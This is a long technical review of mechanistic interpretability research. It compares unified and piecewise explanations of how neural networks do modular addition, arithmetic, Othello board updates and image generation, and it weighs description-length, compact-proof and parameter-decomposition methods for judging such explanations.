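$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top} \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big]$$

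to the logit. Here $b$ and $b'$ run over the five points, $\rho$ gives the matrix for a rearrangement, $a$ is a fixed vector, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each term is the work of a neuron or a few similar ones.

If $z$ is the right answer, then $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$ leaves every point in place. The product $b^{\top}b'$ is then large only when $b$ and $b'$ are the same point, but in that case the last factor is zero, so the sum subtracts nothing large. A wrong $z$ moves some points onto others, which brings large products into the sum and lowers the logit.

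This account contains more than its two predecessors combined. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights for one of the two shuffles have the form their account requires exactly when both of the older observations hold, so for those weights the unified account is just the conjunction of the other two. But it also specifies how a neuron's input weights are related to its output weights, that the vector $a$ is the same for every neuron in a circuit, and that there are neurons for every pair of points. None of this follows from the older observations. We might still be able to state these relations as separate claims, since Wu and colleagues checked several of them one by one, but an explanation without them would not show why the network gets the right answer.

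The extra content also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. On the new account, a complete circuit for the common one needs five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons. The ranking of all the representations by minimum circuit size matches how often the networks learned them. This ranking was not a prediction, since the frequencies were already known, but neither older account had implied it.

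To test their unified account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a proven minimum for a network's accuracy. An inaccurate or incomplete explanation usually gives a poor guarantee. They trained 100 networks on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs of five-card rearrangements. Running a network on every pair took 2.20 seconds and gave its exact accuracy, which averaged 100 per cent. The program based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds, and the accuracy it guaranteed averaged 50.4 per cent. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but gave no useful guarantee for about half. The program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

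Most of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points had no neurons. When Wu and colleagues excluded the 45 networks with either defect, the average guarantee rose to 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks fit both older observations, including those that the unified account does not fit, so the older observations can be true of a network even when the unified account is false of it. The unified account did worse on a different group of 60 rearrangements, where 78 per cent of the networks departed from it.

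The coset account's score of zero is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor guarantee may come from an incomplete explanation or from being too cautious when turning the explanation into a proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been working the way the coset account requires, and the results went in the same direction as before. Those interventions therefore cannot have been strong evidence for the coset account.

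### One abstract algorithm for many networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue more broadly in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, we can identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10.

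A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues propose that the network instead uses *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. A neuron fires when the answer is in such a set. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the candidate with the most support overall.

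They also prove that a network needs only a few frequencies, and that the number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a 90 per cent chance that no wrong answer scores more than nine tenths of what the right answer scores. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times larger. When they trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

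This result goes beyond any list of circuits in one network, which implies nothing about a network trained on a larger modulus. It is less clear that the result goes beyond the older theories. The proof models a network's output as a sum of cosines, $\cos(2\pi f(c-a-b)/n)$, over randomly chosen frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had already found this formula, apart from the weights. Someone who accepted it and assumed that training picks frequencies more or less at random could have derived the same result without mentioning cosets.

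For moduli that do have factors, the coset idea makes a more distinctive prediction, that networks should prefer frequencies that yield exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues found such a preference when the modulus was 66. But they had started from the hypothesis that networks use the exact theorem, and widened it to approximate cosets after finding that many frequencies did not fit. The wider notion is very permissive, because an approximate coset can be a stretch of the circle of almost any length. A cosine is positive over one unbroken half of its circle, so once we know that a neuron follows a cosine at a single frequency, saying that it fires on an approximate coset may add little.

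The abstract account also omits details that the separate accounts include, because it describes only what the networks have in common, so it cannot replace an account of any one network. It applies equally to clocks and pizzas, and therefore leaves out the fact that a pizza's circuits fail when the inputs are on opposite sides of a circle. A researcher predicting the effect of removing one frequency from a particular network would still need to know which kind of circuit the network used.

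The claim of universality also has exceptions. Networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate input, without a trainable embedding, learn about $n/2$ frequencies for a modulus $n$, far more than the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number, but they do not know why. They extend their claim to permutations by treating Stander and colleagues' account as having refuted Chughtai and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this view is too simple.

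*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture of the two almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons grows. The shape of the wave is therefore not essential to solving the task, though it affects how far the right answer stands out from the noise.

### From small networks to large ones

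These networks are easier to explain than language models because they learn one task with a known mathematical structure, and their training includes a steady pressure towards small weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without this or a similar pressure. They also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

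The small networks show that ordinary training can produce a mechanism that is both a single general algorithm and a set of separable circuits. They do not show how often this happens in language models. Queloz and Beckmann raise the suspicion that such mechanisms appear only in networks trained only on modular addition, and answer it with the example of Llama, which also represents sums as positions on circles. The similarity is real, but Llama does not count six months on from August by rotating around a circle of twelve months, which the small networks would have led us to expect because the task is modular addition with a modulus of 12.

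Researchers' difficulties with small networks are probably a better guide to large ones. Two teams studied the same kind of network, with one hidden layer and a task they understood completely, and disagreed about its algorithm. A third team reconciled much of their findings but could explain only about half of the networks it trained in the same way on the same data. Researchers who study a language model cannot run every input or compare the model with a known solution, so they have fewer ways to notice that an account of a circuit is incomplete.

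## Networks that solve a task by many separate rules

The small networks that add modulo 113 can be described either by one rule or by a list of five circuits. Other networks may have no single rule that describes them. For example, a network might add using many separate rules, with some neurons handling results between 150 and 180, others handling results that end in 8, and so on. A list of these rules could then be the complete explanation. It would not replace a unified explanation, because the network would not add by one general procedure.

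### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The main evidence that language models work this way is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using only prompts the models answered correctly. They patched one component at a time and found that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer.

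In Llama3-8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Nikankin and colleagues say the circuit accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance. But their measure compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit that ranked the right answer a close second could also score well.

They then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the last 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers recorded when each of these neurons was active and which answers it made more likely. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two inputs, and often pass information to later neurons.

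An automatic procedure compared the prompts that most activated a neuron with those that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is even". It counted the neuron as following the rule if the overlap was above 60 per cent. The procedure classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. This figure does not measure how much of the model's performance the rules explain, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the rules by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

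An invented example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose three neurons are active for 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the logits of the answers that fit its rule:

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

None of the rules identifies 158 on its own, but together they give it the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are simple and can apply in any order.

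They tested the idea by silencing neurons. When they silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. The model could still answer many prompts because other rules also supported the right answer. When they silenced neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia, silencing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

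If this account is right, the explanation splits well into separate accounts of each rule. Researchers can test each rule on its own, and the architecture determines how neurons that act directly on the answer combine. The network adds up their contributions to each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Neurons that feed later neurons are harder to explain separately, because an account of them has to include what the later neurons do with the information.

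The list also needs a claim that nothing outside it matters much. Without this, it would not imply that the model outputs 158, since some unlisted neuron might raise the logit of 160. This claim is about the whole network, but a researcher can test it without knowing which rules the listed neurons follow. She can replace each unlisted neuron's activation with its average and check whether the model still works.

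The accounts must also specify how strongly each neuron acts, because knowing only which rules apply can lead to a wrong prediction of whether the model will answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to test their idea that the model might fail on prompts to which too few rules applied. The incorrect answers had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total.

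### Positions on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama3.1-8B. They argue that these models add numbers from 0 to 99 with a version of the clock algorithm. Each number $a$ has a position along a line and on four circles:

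$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where the matrix $C$ converts these nine quantities into a vector in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle is an ordinary helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for the version with four.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, one experiment replaced the model's internal state for one number with the helix fitted to another. This raised the logit of the new answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions. The paper also found that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and that later MLPs mostly convert it into an answer.

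However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but concede that the clock could be one of several methods. The evidence for the clock is also weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

Much of the conflict disappears at the level of single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a neuron's input as a sum of waves, and one such wave might be

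$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-8)}{10}.$$

This wave equals 1 when the sum ends in 8, and 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9. If it dominates, we could describe the neuron as reading a position on the circle of length 10, or as following the rule "the result ends in 8". A wave of length 100 with its peak at 65 is above 0.9 for sums from 58 to 72, so it resembles a rule about a range. But it is equally high from 158 to 172, so a researcher could distinguish a wave from a true range rule by checking for a second range.

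The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also fit this picture. The last-digit pathway gives the position on a circle of length 10, and the other gives a rough position on the number line. For 36 + 59, the rough estimate is 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer to any sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, which would be harder to achieve for sums in the thousands. Whether we call it two heuristics or one algorithm seems partly a matter of words.

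How a graph divides the computation may depend on the tool that produced it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats circuit tracing on a simple task in GPT-2. It largely supports the method, but reports hints that different tools of this type break mechanisms down differently.

Researchers still disagree about whether the same step handles every pair of numbers. If a model combines angles in a uniform way, a researcher who understands that step can predict the model's answers to sums she has never tested, but if it uses separate rules, she can infer little about how it handles results from 180 to 210 from how it handles results from 150 to 180. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit the neurons' rule, which suggests that the mechanism is less regular than a uniform combination of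 angles would be.

Arithmetic as a whole also seems less unified than addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked better than the general-purpose compression for subtraction, but worse for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$.

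The 28 adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama are evidence for a shared procedure. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* similarly describes a model that answers questions about months by doing a separate small sum on each of several circles. For 6 + 8 on the circle of length 5, it adds 1 and 3 to get 4. Pushing the model's activations along all the circles at once provided causal evidence that the model uses them. But these sums run in parallel, so researchers could also describe them one circle at a time. Choosing between a single adder and a list of circles is much like choosing between one rule and five circuits in the small networks. All of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026, which may add differently.

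### Whether training favours patchwork

Freeborn argues that patchwork is what we should expect from deep learning unless something works against it. The argument has three premises:

1. Patchwork solutions are *available*. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, including by treating different groups of inputs separately.
2. They are *discoverable*. Training makes small improvements, so it tends to find rules that work for some inputs before it finds one that works for all.
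3. They are *stable*. Once a patchwork fits the training data, the remaining error is too small to push the network towards anything simpler.

Freeborn concludes that a network will generally develop a unified solution only if there is lasting pressure towards simplicity and the task has a simple regularity that the network can represent. Modular addition met both conditions, because the researchers used *weight decay*, which penalises large weights, and the task has a simple rule.

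The first premise is secure. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned random labels without error. There was no rule to find, so the networks must have memorised the examples. But this shows only that patchwork solutions are possible, and unified solutions are possible too. The other two premises are needed to explain why training would produce one kind rather than the other.

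Some good evidence supports the second premise. The small networks memorised their training pairs before they grokked. Freeborn also cites image classifiers that rely on texture or background instead of an object's shape, although this shows what they learned but not the order in which they learned it. The evidence from language models is less clear. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000, and found that heuristics accounted for most of its arithmetic throughout. However, they started at the earliest saved version that was already good at arithmetic, so their results do not show what Pythia learned first.

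The third premise is the weakest for language models. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums right and Pythia 77.2 per cent, so neither had a patchwork of rules accurate enough to remove the pressure to improve. Freeborn could reply that sums are such a small part of the training text that mistakes in them add very little to the training loss. That is plausible, but it would make the pressure weak rather than absent, and models that see more arithmetic might become more unified.

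Freeborn treats the bag of heuristics as what the argument predicts, since nothing in ordinary training specifically favours simple methods for arithmetic. But arithmetic in language models and modular addition in small networks differ in so many ways that comparing them is poor evidence about which difference matters. Developers usually train language models with weight decay too. Freeborn also suggests that language models have trouble because they split numbers into pieces, whereas each number in modular addition has its own token. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, however, every number was a single token. Nikankin and colleagues add that models which split numbers into single digits might give different results, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

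The argument therefore makes it reasonable to expect patchwork, but Freeborn claims only a tendency. We still have to look inside a given network to learn what it does.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) also describes a case where a system's unity came from its design. Two systems learned from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted a curve to the planet's position in the sky over time. The other could only adjust the parameters of an elliptical orbit, from which it calculated the position. The second system found a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that much of the credit belongs to whoever built the ellipse into the system.

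In the same paper, Freeborn links patchwork to the fact that many standard networks divide their inputs into regions and compute a linear function in each. This seems less relevant, because such a network consists of linear pieces whether or not it has learned a general rule. Similarly, a circle drawn with a thousand straight lines can still follow the formula for a circle. The important question is whether one rule determines how the pieces fit together.

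### Two networks that draw the same skull

To find out whether a patchwork matters when the outputs are right, we can compare two networks that behave identically but work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two such networks that produce a picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can draw any neuron's activity as a picture in the same way.

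The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. An algorithm then made random changes to the networks behind the chosen images and sometimes added neurons. This process produced the skull without anyone setting out to make one. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture with new random weights and used gradient descent to train it to copy the skull, and the two images look the same.

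The networks are very different internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides do not match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye, and most changes left the skull recognisable and symmetrical. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They say they chose examples showing each network at its best, and they published the full set.

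They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms in different places to handle one thing, such as the shape of an eye socket. It is entangled because changing one of these mechanisms also disturbs others that should be independent of it.

Fracture favours separate circuit accounts, but entanglement makes them less reliable. If the network draws the left and right sides separately, two accounts describe it better than one, and an explanation that derived both sides from a single symmetrical process would be false. But if one weight affects both sides, neither account alone can predict the effect of changing that weight. A network that uses many separate rules is therefore easy to explain piece by piece only if it is not very entangled.

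The disorder might be an artefact of examining single neurons, since features need not line up with them. Kumar and colleagues tested this by searching for better directions in the activations and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations. These results make an artefact less likely, though some other way of describing the trained network might still reveal order.

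It is much harder to say whether large language models resemble the trained skull network. That network was trained on one picture, so it had no other skulls from which to learn that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on trillions of skulls might become unified. They also don't attribute the problem to gradient descent alone, because in earlier work the algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when it was used to copy a fixed target. In Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and the order of discovery may have mattered more than the algorithm.

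Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. The researchers infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and for animals. But a model with a single mechanism for addition could make the same mistake if it extracted the wrong numbers from the sentence about animals. The conversion into numbers can differ while the addition is shared, as with months and weekdays in Llama.

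GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that also does not show whether it adds stationery and animals with one mechanism or two, because the trained skull network got every pixel right and still had no unified structure. To find out, researchers would have to alter the neurons the model uses to add stationery and check whether it could still add animals.

### One model, several kinds of mechanism

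Some networks seem to combine a shared structure with many local rules. One example is a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but Freeborn recounts that Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from its activations with about 98 per cent accuracy. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that could never occur in a real game.

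Later researchers found that the network updates its internal board using many local rules. Kumar and colleagues quote one rule that updates the squares B4, C4 and D4 if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would instead apply one rule about trapped discs everywhere on the board. So a single account of the internal board may correctly explain how the network chooses moves, but an account of how it updates the board has to list many separate rules.

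According to Freeborn, Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models rely on "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms". On this view, one model uses different internal processes for different tasks, and only some of these processes resemble understanding. The pathways for rough size and last digit show that processes can also run in parallel within a single task.

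If they are right, a model's behaviour can have a unified explanation on some tasks and not on others. Llama, for example, may use one procedure to add months and weekdays and a loose collection of rules to divide. A correct explanation of its arithmetic would then have to include both, though the addition procedure might still explain many facts that would otherwise need separate accounts.

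## Comparing whole and divided explanations by length and proof

A patchwork of separate rules usually takes longer to write down than one general rule, so we might compare explanations by length. The *minimum description length* principle recommends the explanation $E$ that minimises

$$L(E) + L(x \mid E),$$

where $L(E)$ is the number of bits it takes to state $E$, and $L(x \mid E)$ is the number of further bits it takes to recover the data $x$ from it. If $E$ gives the data a probability, the second term is $-\log_2 P(x \mid E)$. An explanation that gives the actual output a probability of one half leaves one bit of error, and an explanation that predicts it with certainty leaves none.

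A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 76,000 bits, because there are 199 possible sums and each entry needs $\log_2 199 \approx 7.6$ bits. A program that adds might take a few hundred bits. Both give every sum correctly, so the principle favours the program. But if the data include only a network's outputs, the principle favours the program even when the network contains the table. To avoid this, researchers have to include the network's activations, or the results of altering the network, in the data.

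Ayonrinde and Jaburi use almost the same sum to define when an explanation is *hard to vary*. It is hard to vary if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. If we measure complexity in bits, this means no small edit reduces the total description length. They also warn that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. One account might posit more entities than another and still take fewer bits to state, because a single formula describes all its entities.

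### The cost of repeating a template

Suppose that $n$ circuit accounts follow the same template, which takes $T$ bits to state, and that each account needs $s$ bits of its own. Stated separately, they cost $n(T+s)$ bits. Stated together, with the template given only once, they cost $T + ns$. Separation therefore costs

$$n(T+s) - (T+ns) = (n-1)T \text{ bits}.$$

For addition in Llama, the template would describe the 28 neurons, and the remaining bits would describe how the model converts months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. If the template took 1,000 bits and each conversion took 200, the four separate accounts would total 4,800 bits and the joint statement would take 1,800.

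The joint statement is 3,000 bits shorter than the four separate accounts combined because the accounts have a lot in common. Each account contains the whole template, so a reader who has all four can still derive everything the joint statement implies. Similarly, compressing a computer file doesn't add content, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original.

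The saving also doesn't reliably show what the circuits share. Like one of Kitcher's patterns, the template could leave the neurons blank, and we would save $(n-1)T$ bits even if each task used its own neurons. The calculation leaves out evidence entirely. Researchers may have tested each of the four accounts separately, however much their wording overlaps.

A shared template may fit each task less well than a separate account would. Suppose the separate accounts give the model's actual output a probability of 0.99 on every prompt, and the joint account gives it 0.9. Over 10,000 prompts, encoding the errors takes 145 bits for the separate accounts and 1,520 for the joint one. The template saves 3,000 bits, which is more than this difference, so the joint account is shorter in total. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference grows to about 13,750 bits, and the separate accounts are shorter. Comparing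 total lengths is a sensible way to decide how much detail the data support, but the result depends on the number of prompts as well as on the network.

The length of an explanation also depends on the language in which we state it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi define length relative to a background theory. For example, before anyone had described induction heads, an account that mentioned them would have had to explain what they do, whereas now it can just name them. Because the template is now part of the background theory, both $T$ in the calculation above and the length added by separating the explanations have shrunk to almost nothing.

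By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference matters little when the explanations are enormous. But a translator could easily be longer than 3,000 bits, so changing the language could reverse a comparison between a few circuit accounts.

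### Explanations as proofs

We can also compare explanations by how much they let us prove with a limited amount of computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. The proof consists of a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns $b$, and a mathematical argument that the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The paper measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

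We can always prove that the network's accuracy is at least zero without any computation, or prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input. An explanation is useful if it yields a guarantee close to the exact accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random initialisations, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The models all work in much the same way, with the head attending mostly to the largest number and copying it to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

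The researchers devised 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Method | Operations | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Separating the network's three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treating all much smaller numbers alike | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplifying the attention scores and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

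The second method relies on the network's output depending on three paths: one determines which numbers the head attends to, another determines what it copies from them, and a direct path bypasses the head. Because of how these paths combine, the method only needs to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Dividing the network makes the proof much shorter here, whereas dividing the explanation with the shared template made it longer.

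The faster methods show how dividing an explanation can lose information. Suppose the network's margin of success is the sum of two parts, $f = y$ and $g = 10 - y + z$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. The sum is $10 + z$, so it is never below 10. But if we minimize each part separately, we get 0 for $f$ (when $y$ is 0) and 0 for $g$ (when $y$ is 10 and $z$ is 0), and can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. Both minima are correct, but they require different values of $y$, so they can't occur together.

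Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by averaging $g$ over $z$ and moving the average into the first part. In the example, the first part becomes $y + (10.5 - y) = 10.5$, and what remains of the second is at worst −0.5, so the guarantee is 10 again. For the third method in the table, this raised the average guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with roughly the same amount of computation. The loss came from replacing each part with a single worst-case number, so stating the full descriptions of $f$ and $g$ separately would lose nothing.

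More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. One group of methods assumes that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. For proofs of about the same length, networks that fit this assumption more closely had higher guarantees.

### Small errors that build up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small unexplained errors can add up. In their networks, a matrix of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Replacing the product with a very simple approximation caused only a small error. But when they approximated each of the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

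If 1,000 unrelated errors are each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, their total will usually be within about 0.3 of zero, but it could be as large as 10. A researcher who knows only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10. To do better, she needs a further claim about how the errors combine. Multiplying the matrices out might give her evidence for this claim, but it takes more computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up, and suggest that researchers may have to replace guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

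Even if a list of circuit accounts is nearly right about every circuit, it therefore may not be nearly right about the whole network. Inferring one from the other requires a further claim about all the circuits jointly, like a composition rule, even if the claim is only that their errors are unrelated. A researcher could still test this claim separately by comparing the combined prediction with the network's behaviour.

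The problem gets worse in deeper networks. Later researchers have used compact proofs to compare accounts of how small networks combine permutations, but had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one from a *crosscoder*, a set of features trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. If layer $l$ can enlarge a difference in its input by at most a factor of $K_l$, the error after that layer satisfies

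$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $t_l$ is the new error that arises at the layer. If every $K_l$ is 2, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers.

Part of $t_l$ comes from interactions between features. In MLP layers, the researchers approximate each neuron's response using only the feature that contributes most to its input. They count the other features' contributions as interaction.

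They tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60 per cent, and the features still reconstructed the activations almost as well. In one layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary crosscoder.

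Only the features changed, not the story-writing model, so how much the parts of a network interact depends partly on how researchers divide it. A large interaction may therefore be a reason to look for a better division before concluding that the network cannot be divided. This approach has limits, because a heavier penalty roughly halved how well the crosscoder could replace the layer. The method also gives meaningful bounds only for single MLP layers, not yet for the full model.

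### Dividing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights instead of its activations. The aim is to find parts with four properties:

- They add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary on any given input.
- The others can be removed from that input's calculation, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

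Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It estimates how much each part contributed to an output. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published later that year, removes parts at random to find which are necessary. It also scales better, because it builds the parts from small pieces of single weight matrices. Each piece responds to one direction in the activations and writes to one other direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this early work dealt mainly with toy models, where the methods could recover known mechanisms. Others used the stochastic method to find induction heads in a small transformer and to divide a single layer of GPT-2 small.

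The third property matters most for whether separate accounts can be combined. Suppose a network uses one weight, $w$, for addition with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Someone proposes four parts, one per task, each containing $w$, and a leftover part of $-3w$ so that the total is still $w$. On a prompt about months, the months part alone gives the right output, so the other parts seem unnecessary. But if we keep all four task parts and remove only the leftover, the weight becomes $4w$ and the output is wrong. The proposal fails because it includes $w$ four times when the network contains it only once.

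Under the minimum description length principle, this repetition would only count against an explanation by making it longer, whereas the third property rules it out. If the network really had four sets of weights for addition, four parts would satisfy the property. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate part for every input in the training data. These parts could reproduce every output perfectly without having anything to do with how the network works.

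A decomposition with the third property also lets researchers combine accounts of single prompts. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and another set does so for a second prompt, a network containing both sets should give nearly the right output on both. Running this network directly tests whether the two accounts are compatible, and separately drawn attribution graphs are not guaranteed to pass.

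Nobody can try every combination of removals, so the 2026 method trains on random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. Bushnaq and colleagues added the search because they found that, without it, removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts could make the output worse than a random guess.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided the model's 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads, so an account that lists heads may divide the network in the wrong places. The model predicted text almost as well as the original when it used all the pieces, but with only the necessary ones it did about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training.

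One of their examples lets us calculate the interaction between two MLP pieces. After an opening angle bracket and "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the first piece lowers this to 0.158, removing the second lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops are therefore 0.389 and 0.304, and the joint drop is 0.501, which is 0.192 less than their sum, an interaction of −0.192. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the bracket's probability to the probability of anything else), the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the effects add up almost exactly. This is only one prompt, and the close match does not mean that the pieces work separately, since one of them feeds neurons that feed the other.

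Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that was active at the start of emoticons. They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", making a surprised face, and the edit had the intended effect. This is some evidence that an account of one piece can predict the effect of altering it. However, they chose this task because the model seemed to use only a few pieces for it, and a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did better than the edit.

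The decomposition is much less reliable when someone looks for its weaknesses. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so these pieces can matter a great deal in some combinations.

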